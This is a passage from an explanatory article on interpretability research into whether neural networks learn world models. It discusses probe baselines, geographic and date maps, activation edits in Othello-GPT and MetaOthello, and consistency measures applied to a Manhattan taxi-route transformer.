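| Probe on the input | 94% | 22% |
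| Probe on the output | 90% | 15% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 93% | 25% |
| Control task | 91% | 12% |
| Probe on the trained network | 95% | 70% |
| Selectivity | 4 points | 58 points |

The 95 percent accuracy in the kitchen example means little because the probe on the input already gets 94 percent. With 200 test cases, the difference would be two cases. The network may well encode whether it is in the kitchen, but it could have copied this from the floor sensor.

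The 70 percent in the square example is much better evidence. The best baseline is wrong in 75 percent of cases, while the probe on the trained network is wrong in only 30 percent, so the network has combined the moves into a position. The researcher should also check where the errors fall. If the probe usually misses by one square, the network probably represents the position only approximately. Errors scattered over the whole floor would suggest that it tracks the position on some routes and loses it on others.

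### Linear and nonlinear probes

The argument for linear probes is that they can do little computation of their own. If the activations held only a list of moves, a large probe could still work out the robot's square by replaying them. When a linear probe succeeds, it shows that the square is available in the activations in a simple form.

The argument for nonlinear probes is that a network may encode a fact in a form that a weighted sum of its activations cannot recover. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe how language models arrange the months in a circle. A weighted sum of a circle's two coordinates rises along half the circle and falls along the other half, so a linear probe for the month's number would do badly on them, even though together they identify every month.

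Hewitt and Liang found a similar limit when they trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, the best nonlinear one scored 92.8 percent, against 91.0 for the simpler kind. They also made a nonlinear part-of-speech probe more selective by shrinking it. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while keeping almost all its accuracy.

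The gap can be far larger. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations during reasoning. A linear probe reached 32 percent, while an attention probe, which learns how to weight activations from different positions, reached 88 percent. An attention probe trained on random labels scored no better than chance, and the study concluded that the successful probe was reading out information rather than computing the answer. But if the labels were random for each question, no probe could have predicted them on new questions, regardless of how much it could compute. By contrast, Hewitt and Liang's labels are random but consistent for each word, so a probe with enough capacity can learn them.

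*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, which is how compactly someone could describe the labels given the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

A reasonable approach is to start with a linear probe and then see how much a nonlinear one adds. In the largest model, Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.93 for places, compared with 0.91 for the linear probe, so the choice of probe made little difference. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the activations may still encode the fact, but the controls have to show that the probe did not compute it.

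### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark also recovered the year in which historical figures died, with an R² of 0.84 in the largest model. The score was only 0.36 for places within New York City. They concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", but made clear that a map is not a model of how the world changes.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could supply the map itself. If a model encodes only which country a place is in, the probe can learn the latitude and longitude of each country and put every place at its country's centre. Barenholtz later calculated that giving every place the average coordinates of its country yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than the score of any model that Gurnee and Tegmark tested.

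To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could still encode membership of regions that cross borders.

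The other objection, raised by Li and colleagues, is that counts of which words occur together already contain rough geography. Karkada and colleagues explain this by assuming that how often two place names or dates occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the distance between them. The components of word vectors trained on such counts then vary in waves across the map or timeline. The strongest components vary slowly, for example from one coast to the other, and weaker ones add finer detail. A linear probe can add up these waves to recover the coordinates, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line.

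For evenly spaced words, the theory also predicts that when a probe uses r components to recover a position in D dimensions, its squared error falls roughly as r^(−1/D). Halving the error takes twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2). The predicted shapes matched those found in both word vectors and the internal representations of language models. The shapes were also surprisingly robust. When Karkada and colleagues removed the counts of months occurring with other months, the circle of months survived, because words such as "ski" and "beach" still indicated the season.

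Barenholtz measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result static vectors can reproduce. Besides ordinary word vectors, he used entity vectors, which have a separate entry for each Wikipedia article and so do not confuse places that share a name. These scores cover the places and people that have an entity vector:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
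|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, static word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on dates, but Llama is clearly more precise on places. The comparison somewhat favors the entity vectors, because each vector is already tied to the right place, while the language models have to infer which place a name refers to.

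Barenholtz argues that most of Llama's advantage over word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama, though that was still higher than the 0.06 for GloVe. When he removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, R² for coordinates fell almost to zero.

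However, a new probe that Barenholtz trained on what remained could still partly order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama therefore encodes some local geographic information beyond country labels and simple word associations, though Barenholtz cautions that richer word associations might also explain this result.

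He also held out whole continents, and probes on every representation then did worse than guessing the average. This seems to count against a map, though the failure may partly come from the probe. If the map consists of waves, as Karkada and colleagues propose, we shouldn't expect a linear probe fitted to four continents to extrapolate correctly to the fifth, even if the network represents the fifth correctly in its own coordinates.

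*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used a different baseline. It kept a language model's word embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, and randomised all later processing 100 times. The R² of a spatial probe fell to about 0.38 by the last layer in the randomised versions and was clearly higher in the trained model. So the trained layers do more than pass on the geography in the embeddings. Word associations could still explain the higher R², since the later layers could be learning more of them.

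The disagreement is partly about what "beyond text statistics" means. The letters in "Lisbon" do not contain its latitude, so the network must have learned the connection in training. It can learn this from text because people tend to mention nearby places together. A network that absorbs these patterns has a rough map, which may be no more than a table of associations. The evidence suggests that the map is more precise than static vectors provide, at least in Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz tested no larger model, so his results don't show how much more the newest models contain.

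Invented worlds give researchers more control over the text. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes small networks trained on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so no names or customs could reveal its location. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) shows that the form of a network's representation depends on the task. Networks trained on distances arranged the cities in threads, while those trained on compass directions arranged them in clusters. A probe designed for a flat map might therefore miss the same information in another shape.

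Maps of famous places are also a favourable case, because the training text mentions those places so often. For spatial reasoning tasks, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports R² values of at most 0.37 to 0.40 and describes the representations as fragmented and dependent on the wording of the task.

### When past observations contain the hidden state

Takens's theorem implies a similar problem for networks that receive measurements over time. The pendulum shows how easily a probe can mislead. Suppose the pendulum makes small swings that take two seconds there and back, and a network receives only its angle every quarter of a second.

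No single reading contains the speed. But if xₜ is the latest angle and xₜ₋₁ the one before, the formula for a small swing gives

speed = 3.14xₜ − 4.44xₜ₋₁

The speed is a weighted sum of the last two readings, so a linear probe on those readings recovers it perfectly without any network. If the researcher compared the network only with a probe on the latest reading, the network would seem to have learned a hidden variable, when it might only have stored the previous reading. The right baseline is a probe on a window of past readings.

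For larger swings the relation is no longer linear, and Takens's theorem can guide the choice of window length. *Stochastic embeddings of dynamical phenomena through variational autoencoders* (2020) notes that the theorem guarantees only that the reconstruction preserves the topology of the original states. The reconstruction may stretch and bend them, so small measurement errors can have large effects. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (2024) adds that the theorem does not determine which past readings work best.

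If a linear probe can read the state from a network's activations but not from a window of the same readings, the network has at least turned a distorted reconstruction of the state into a simpler one. But the researcher should also test an untrained network here. *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (2026) analyses networks that add each new reading to a transformed memory of earlier ones. Even with random weights, such a memory would mix past readings, and a linear probe might be able to separate them.

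### Why a probe supports at most a state map

A probe that passes all these controls supports the claim that the network has learned a state map for the kinds of cases tested, but it does not show that the network uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this limit of their own probes, which might combine simpler features that the model uses instead.

Nor does it show that the network has a transition model. For the pendulum, this rule predicts the next reading:

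next angle = 1.41xₜ − xₜ₋₁

A network could predict a pendulum's motion perfectly by storing two readings of its position and applying a fixed rule to them. A linear probe would also read the pendulum's speed perfectly from the stored readings, although the network never calculates it. Shortening the string would make the pendulum swing faster and the rule fail, but we couldn't predict this failure from the probe's score on the original pendulum.

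## Changing the represented state and checking the output

A probe can read a fact that the network never uses. A layer may contain thousands of activations, and Li and colleagues note in their definition of a world model that some linear combination of so many numbers is likely to match some simple fact about the world. To find out whether the network uses a fact, researchers change the activations that encode it and check whether the output changes to match. Poulet and Hedwig ran the same kind of test when they silenced the cricket's interneuron.

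### The intervention procedure

Suppose a probe can tell from a robot vacuum's network whether the robot is in the kitchen or the hall. To reach its charger, the robot has to turn left from the kitchen and right from the hall.

1. Choose a direction, which is a list of numbers, one for each activation in the layer. The probe's weights can supply it. So can an average difference, which is the mean activations in the hall minus the mean activations in the kitchen.
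2. Write down what the edited state implies. If the robot is in the kitchen and the edit changes the encoded room to the hall, the robot should turn right.
3. Edit the activations and run the rest of the network.
4. Count how often the output matches the prediction, using cases that played no part in choosing the direction, the layer or the size of the edit.
5. Repeat the count with no edit, with a random edit of the same size, and with an edit to a different fact.

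The simplest edit is an addition, in which α sets the size:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The results for the robot in the kitchen might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Robot turns right |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Random direction, same size | 6% |
| Wrong target: battery level changed from high to low | 5% |
| Room changed from kitchen to hall | 84% |

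With no edit, the robot almost never turns right. The random edit shows that a disturbance of this size isn't enough to make it turn right, and the wrong-target edit shows that changing another meaningful fact isn't enough either. If the random edit had produced right turns 70 percent of the time, the 84 percent would be weak evidence that the content of the edit mattered.

An average difference includes everything that tends to differ between the two rooms, such as the floor tiles, so an edit based on it may change more than the room. Researchers can also erase a fact by removing the part of the activations that lies along its direction, to test whether the network's output depends on that fact. In a third method, activation patching, they copy activations from one input into the network while it processes another.

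### Othello-GPT and the impossible boards

Two people play Othello on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a square can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds the square.

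*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a network called Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its input is a list of moves, each written as one of 60 tokens that stand for the playable squares, and it was never given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, so memorising whole games can't explain the result.

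They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 percent on the trained network, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes therefore could not work out the board from an untrained network's random encoding of the moves.

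The team edited the board by adjusting the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one square. They had to do this in five successive layers, because later layers also use information that an edit to one layer leaves unchanged. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4, but the next layer restored its original colour. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

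If an edited board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. Across 1,000 boards that could occur in legal play, they found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Since both lists contain N moves, every illegal move included means a legal one missed, so any case with an error has at least two. At least 94 percent of the edited cases must therefore have had no errors.

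Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. After these edits, the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without them. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because the network cannot have stored responses to move sequences that don't exist. It must have worked out the legal moves from the encoded board, or at least from the relevant parts of it.

Li and colleagues also changed each square's encoding in turn and measured the effect on the probability of the network's preferred move. Changing the squares that made the move legal had a large effect, and changing the others almost always had a smaller one. This satisfies the targeting test. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons that depend on more of the board.

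### Mine, yours and empty

A linear probe can fail because researchers are looking for the wrong fact. The first study labelled discs by colour and concluded that the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, and the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a fixed weighted sum that detects "mine" cannot also detect "black".

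The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer flipped a disc and left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

The "empty" part of the map is weaker evidence of a world model than the colours. Apart from the four centre squares, which always hold discs, a square is occupied if and only if its token has appeared in the input. Attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, pass this along in the first layer, and a probe can identify empty squares with 98.9 percent accuracy partway through that layer. An equally simple function of the input gives the same information, so only the colours meet the conditions for a learned world model.

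Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the board encoding does not explain all of the network's predictions. If the network always computed the board first, the board should become readable at an earlier layer than the legal moves. But from about move 30, the legal moves sometimes became readable first, increasingly often as the game went on. Late in the game there are few empty squares and many of them are legal moves, so the network may be using simpler cues. Editing the board in this half of the game still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the encoded board still affects the predictions.

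### Many local rules

These edits do not show how the network computes the board or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error.

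The team found 610 other neurons that each responded, with very few misses or false alarms, to a group of disc patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move linked to a neuron's patterns by an average of 1.5 percent, but changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03 percent. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is a useful cue because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

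A network that uses local rules can still have a causal map of the state, since some of the rules compute the colours and others use the colours to find legal moves. But the local rules are evidence against the network having a compact set of rules that applies in the same way everywhere on the board, which is closer to what Mitchell asks of a world model.

Commenters on the report argued that a transformer may have no better option than to use many independent heuristics. The network has only eight layers, and a layer cannot use the finished board from the previous move to compute the current one, because both boards are finished at the same depth. One commenter added that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If the same checks ran in parallel, they might look like a collection of unrelated rules. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that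 the network uses independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm.

Researchers have since looked for board encodings in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) applied new probing methods to several language models, and later work cites it as a replication. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes research that found linear encodings even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

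### MetaOthello: two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks like Othello-GPT on variants of Othello, including mixtures of two variants. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. The input has no label for which game is being played, and the same moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards.

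The researchers used directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello boards to edit boards in another variant. These edits worked nearly as well as those based on the variant's own probe, even for DelFlank, where the similarity between the two probes' directions was only about 0.67 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The network therefore seems to use largely the same board encoding for both games. The result also shows that an edit can work without exactly the right direction, so a successful edit does not prove that the researchers have found the encoding's precise form.

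The network still has to distinguish the games. Chawla and colleagues traced this distinction to a short pathway in layers 4 and 5 of the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip. They edited the pathway while the moves so far were legal in both games, and measured the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Ordinary Othello's share of this probability was 0.48 without an edit. It rose to 0.68 when they pushed the pathway towards ordinary Othello and fell to 0.01 when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. As a wrong-target control, they edited the next most relevant attention head in layer 5 along its own direction, and the share did not change.

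These results come from small networks, each trained only once on equal mixtures of the two games. They extend the original finding from one set of rules to several, but they don't show how a network would represent rules absent from its training data.

### When an edit fails

An edit can fail even though the network uses the information, because the network may store it in several places. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave language models five worked examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new case. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe on the last token of the examples identified the task with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations at that position with average activations from a different task. The model never switched tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they edited.

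A model may use a piece of information even if changing the activations at one position has no effect on its output. In one test, setting the activations at a single position to zero did not reduce the model's accuracy, which suggests that it could get the same information from the other examples. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the layer 8 activations at every position in the examples, the model switched from repeating a word to capitalising it in 48 of 50 cases. Replacing them with activations from random sources or with noise of the same size did not have this effect.

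The 96 percent comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs, the average was 16.7 percent, and only seven pairs reached 50 percent. The edit also failed between two versions of the capitalising task that differed only in whether the answer ended with a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that they had transferred a template for the form of the output rather than an abstract representation of the task. The probe correctly detected that the activations differed between tasks, but "task" may have been the wrong label for what the model used.

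The restored disc in Othello-GPT is a similar case across layers. A failed edit at one position or layer is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a fact. Researchers should try editing several positions and layers together, and run the random and wrong-target edits on the same positions and layers. They should choose this combination using separate data, as they would when choosing a layer for a probe.

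### Facts that do not reach the answer

A model can also encode the right answer but output a wrong one. Ding and Zhang (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026) tested language models on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions that agreed with common sense. On 80 questions that contradicted it, the probe recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9 percent of the time in each of eight models. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

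Different edits to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave different results:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the answer direction | Removes 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed version |
| Erase a random direction | Almost no change in that difference |
| Push the activations along the answer direction | Accuracy changes by at most 2.5 percentage points |
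| Copy the whole state from a matched common-sense question | Corrects 57% of 42 wrong answers |

Erasing the direction changes the output, but Ding and Zhang measured this on questions that agreed with common sense. The model may use the direction differently on the questions it gets wrong. The copied state is also hard to interpret because it comes from layer 27, near the end of the model, where it may already contain the other question's answer. If the two questions had the same correct answer, copying the state could correct the response without improving how the model uses the premises.

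### When an edit pushes the output directly

The same problem can affect any edit. In the robot, a direction could include the activation that drives the wheels to the right. Adding that direction would make the robot turn right regardless of which room its network encoded. A random edit would probably not reveal this, because a random direction is unlikely to change that activation much.

A better check is to edit the same fact in situations where it should have different consequences. In Othello, suppose it is Black's turn and an edit changes C4 from white to black. Considering only row 4:

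| Row 4 before the edit | Effect of making C4 black |
|---|---|
| B4 empty, C4 white, D4 black | B4 stops being legal, because it no longer traps C4 |
| A4 empty, B4 white, C4 white, D4 empty | A4 becomes legal, because it now traps B4 |

An edit that pushed the output directly would favour or suppress the same moves on every board. Nanda and colleagues added their directions at every layer, including late ones, but they averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 different cases, which such an edit could not achieve. Their edit must have changed something that the network combined with the rest of the board.

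MetaOthello describes an edit that mainly relabels the output. One variant of the game, Iago, uses the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the tokens for the squares. Chawla and colleagues found a single rotation of the activations that converted the encoding of one game into that of the other. When they gave the network ordinary Othello moves and applied the rotation at any of the first seven layers, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly throughout the game. At the eighth and last layer, the rotation worked well for the first prediction but less well as the game went on. They explain that an edit so late can translate the output but cannot redirect the computation that produced it. Testing only the first prediction would have missed this decline.

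Another check is whether later layers represent the edited state. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the mixed network towards NoMidFlip at layer 5, the network switched to a different set of legal moves, but its encoding of the NoMidFlip board hardly changed, even on squares where the two games' boards differed.

### Why a successful edit supports only a state map

An edit that passes these checks shows that the network has a causal state map, at least for the kinds of cases tested. In Othello, the edits test the step from the current board to the legal moves, but not the step from one board to the next, which a transition model would compute.

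The chess program that looks up each position in a table of move sequences would pass the intervention test without a transition model. If someone replaced the position it had looked up with another one, the program would give the right moves for the new position. But after the next move, it would look up the position from the full list of moves again, so the replacement would have no further effect. To test for a transition model, researchers have to check whether editing a state also changes the states that follow later moves.

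Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes which discs the latest move flipped. This looks more like a transition, since flipped discs are the difference between one board and the next. Subtracting the encoding for one disc changed the predicted moves, with an average error of 0.486, compared with 1.686 without the edit. A transformer with eight layers cannot apply 60 updates one after another, and Nanda and colleagues treat the encoding as a clue to how the network computes the board, not as proof that it updates the board move by move.

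MetaOthello tested a network trained on both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, using lists of moves that were legal in both games. An edit towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board probe at layer 5 from 67.1 to 77.4 percent. Here the encoded game did affect how the network computed the board, but a network with a separate set of local rules for each game could behave the same way.

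Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of the game in Othello-GPT's activations. Their linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and told apart three kinds of violation (playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and moving out of turn). They also measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. The distance was larger for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The probes show that the activations carry information about broken rules, but Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. Recognising an illegal move also requires less than computing the board after a legal one, since it takes only the previous board and a check on the move.

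Cao and colleagues also describe research by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two openings lead to the same board, this network may predict a move after one but not after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had read the board from their own network trained on championship games with an error of only 9.4 percent, so being able to read the board fairly accurately from a network doesn't guarantee that the network will treat identical boards the same way.

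## Checking that behaviour fits one consistent world

In Othello, the board and the player to move determine which moves are legal, so the network trained on championship games is inconsistent when it treats identical boards differently. Researchers can look for such inconsistencies without examining the network's internals, by comparing the continuations it allows after different histories. The continuations should be the same if two histories lead to the same state and should differ if they lead to different states.

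In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned these requirements into two measures they call compression and distinction. Both measures apply to any world with a finite number of states in which each action leads to exactly one next state, such as a board game or a street map.

### Why the next move is not enough

An older test checks whether the network's most probable next move after each history is legal. In principle, a network that identified exactly the legal moves after every history would match the world exactly. But a network that comes close to this may still have learned almost nothing about the world.

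Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A network that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. But a column becomes illegal only when it is full, so on a board 1,000 rows high this network predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two distinct states of the smallest model of such a world, at least one continuation is valid from only one of them. That continuation may be long. For example, if every column on two Connect Four boards has at least ten free spaces, both boards allow the same sequences of ten moves. A test therefore has to use continuations long enough to distinguish the two states.

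### Compression and distinction on a small street grid

An imaginary town has 12 intersections in three rows of four, numbered 1 to 4 along the top, 5 to 8 in the middle and 9 to 12 at the bottom. Every street is one-way and runs east (E) or south (S). A taxi starts at 1.

Compression compares histories that lead to the same place. A taxi reaches 6 whether it drives east then south or south then east. Suppose a network allows exactly the legal routes after the first history, but after the second it omits the street running south from 7. Its most probable move at 7 is still east, which is legal, so it passes the older test. It also allows the same next moves, east (E) and south (S), after both histories. But it allows the continuation ES only after the first. A pair of histories scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both and 0 if it doesn't, so this pair scores 0.

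Distinction concerns histories that lead to different places. Intersections 6 and 7 both allow E and S, but a taxi at 6 can go east twice, while one at 7 can go east only once. The continuations EE, ESE and SEE reveal this, since they are valid from 6 and not from 7. Each is minimal, which means that no earlier part of it already separates the two intersections. Call this set B, and let D be the set of all continuations, minimal or not, that are valid from 6 and not from 7. B̂ and D̂ are the corresponding sets for the network, based on what it allows after a history leading to 6 and after one leading to 7. Then

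recall = |B ∩ D̂| / |B|

precision = |B̂ ∩ D| / |B̂|

where |B| is the number of continuations in B. Recall falls when the network misses real differences, and precision falls when it draws false ones. Suppose the network is right after the history leading to 6 and makes one mistake after the history leading to 7:

| Mistake after the history leading to 7 | B̂ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
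| None | EE, ESE, SEE | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Leaves out the street south from 7 | S, EE, ESE | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Adds a street east from 8 | EES, ESE, SEE | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Treats 7 as if it were 6 | Empty | Undefined | 0/3 |

In the second row, S is a false difference, because the real town has a street south from both intersections. In the third row, EE no longer distinguishes the intersections, because the network allows it after both histories.

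A network has to do well on both measures. The Connect Four network would score perfectly on compression because it treats all histories alike, but its recall would be 0.

Real networks give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its moves gets more than 1 percent. To test compression, they sample 30 continuations after one history and check whether the network also allows them after the other. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0. If each continuation has 50 moves, that makes 1,500 checks, and a network that failed one check in 1,500 at random would score 0 on about 63 percent of pairs. A low compression score can therefore come from rare errors as well as from a badly wrong map. The score also depends on the cut-off, since a move with a probability of 1.1 percent after one history and 0.9 percent after the other counts as a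 contradiction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) treats such thresholds as a weakness and offers a test based on adversarial sequences that doesn't use them.

### A taxi network without a map

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks received only routes written as tokens, each route giving a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks.

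On ordinary routes they did very well. Between 96 and 99 percent of the routes they generated for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and 97 percent of those from the first network were the shortest possible. The consistency measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Top move legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
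| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly, but it allowed different continuations in half of the cases where two histories led to the same state. When the researchers compared only the next move, the network allowed the same moves in every such case, a compression score of 100 percent.

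The other two networks have low recall partly because their training data contain no indirect routes. Even a network with a perfect map should therefore give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the measure counts that low probability as evidence that the street is missing from the network's map.

To visualise the contradictions, the team drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a new street only when a route was impossible without one. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. The team also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the network's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes do not explain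 the network's errors.

Along with the contradictions, the researchers found a practical weakness. They replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1 percent of moves at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 percent, and at 10 percent it fell to 8. For the random-walk network, 97 percent of routes were still valid with half of the moves replaced at random, and 74 percent with three quarters replaced. That last figure dropped to 51 percent when each replacement was the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

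Othello shows the same contrast between kinds of training data. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while the one trained on random games scored 0.98, with nearly perfect distinction. The successful board edits on random games therefore agree with the behavioural test. Language models did worse on small seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21, meaning it usually judged some further statement differently when the same facts were worded differently. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a model can answer perfectly and still judge inconsistently.

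### Moving the taxi inside the network

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an almost complete map in the activations of the random-walk network. They used the weights that Vafa's team had released in 2024, so the network, its training routes and the street map were the same.

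The researchers calculated a direction for each intersection from average activations and used these directions to edit the taxi's encoded position. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination, so it should drive east. They subtract the direction for its actual position and add the one for the intersection one block north of the destination. If the network relies on the encoded position, its next move should now be south.

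The edited network chose the right move for the new position in 93.0 percent of 200 such scenes. It did so in 8.0 percent when the researchers used directions for random intersections, and the unedited network never did. The researchers had also used these scenes to choose the strength of the edit, so the 93.0 percent figure may be slightly too high. A larger test covered 24,877 scenes and 4,202 intersections. The edit worked in at least one scene for 99.3 percent of the intersections, in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 percent, and in every scene for 65.8 percent.

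The team also tested whether the network represents the streets. They inserted the direction for one intersection, fed the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection came first in 76.6 percent of cases and among the top five in 93.3 percent, which is evidence of a transition model. A linear probe could also read the next intersection from the network's activations in 89.2 percent of cases, even for starting points left out of the probe's training. But the activations encode latitude and longitude very accurately, so a probe might find some answers just by shifting the position one block in the direction of the move. The insertion test is stronger because the network computes the step itself. However, in two smaller networks that navigate better, the correct intersection was among the top five for only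 39.7 and 17.5 percent of streets, although probes could still read most of the connections. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success on the insertion test as good evidence of a transition model and failure as weak evidence against one.

The model chooses its route using a signal that is separate from the map and encodes the compass bearing of the destination. When the researchers removed this signal, more than 99 percent of moves remained legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 percent.

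### Why a good map produced impossible streets

Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets to the network losing track of where the taxi is. The network represents each of about 4,500 intersections as a direction in a space of only a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger, and the network then makes a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

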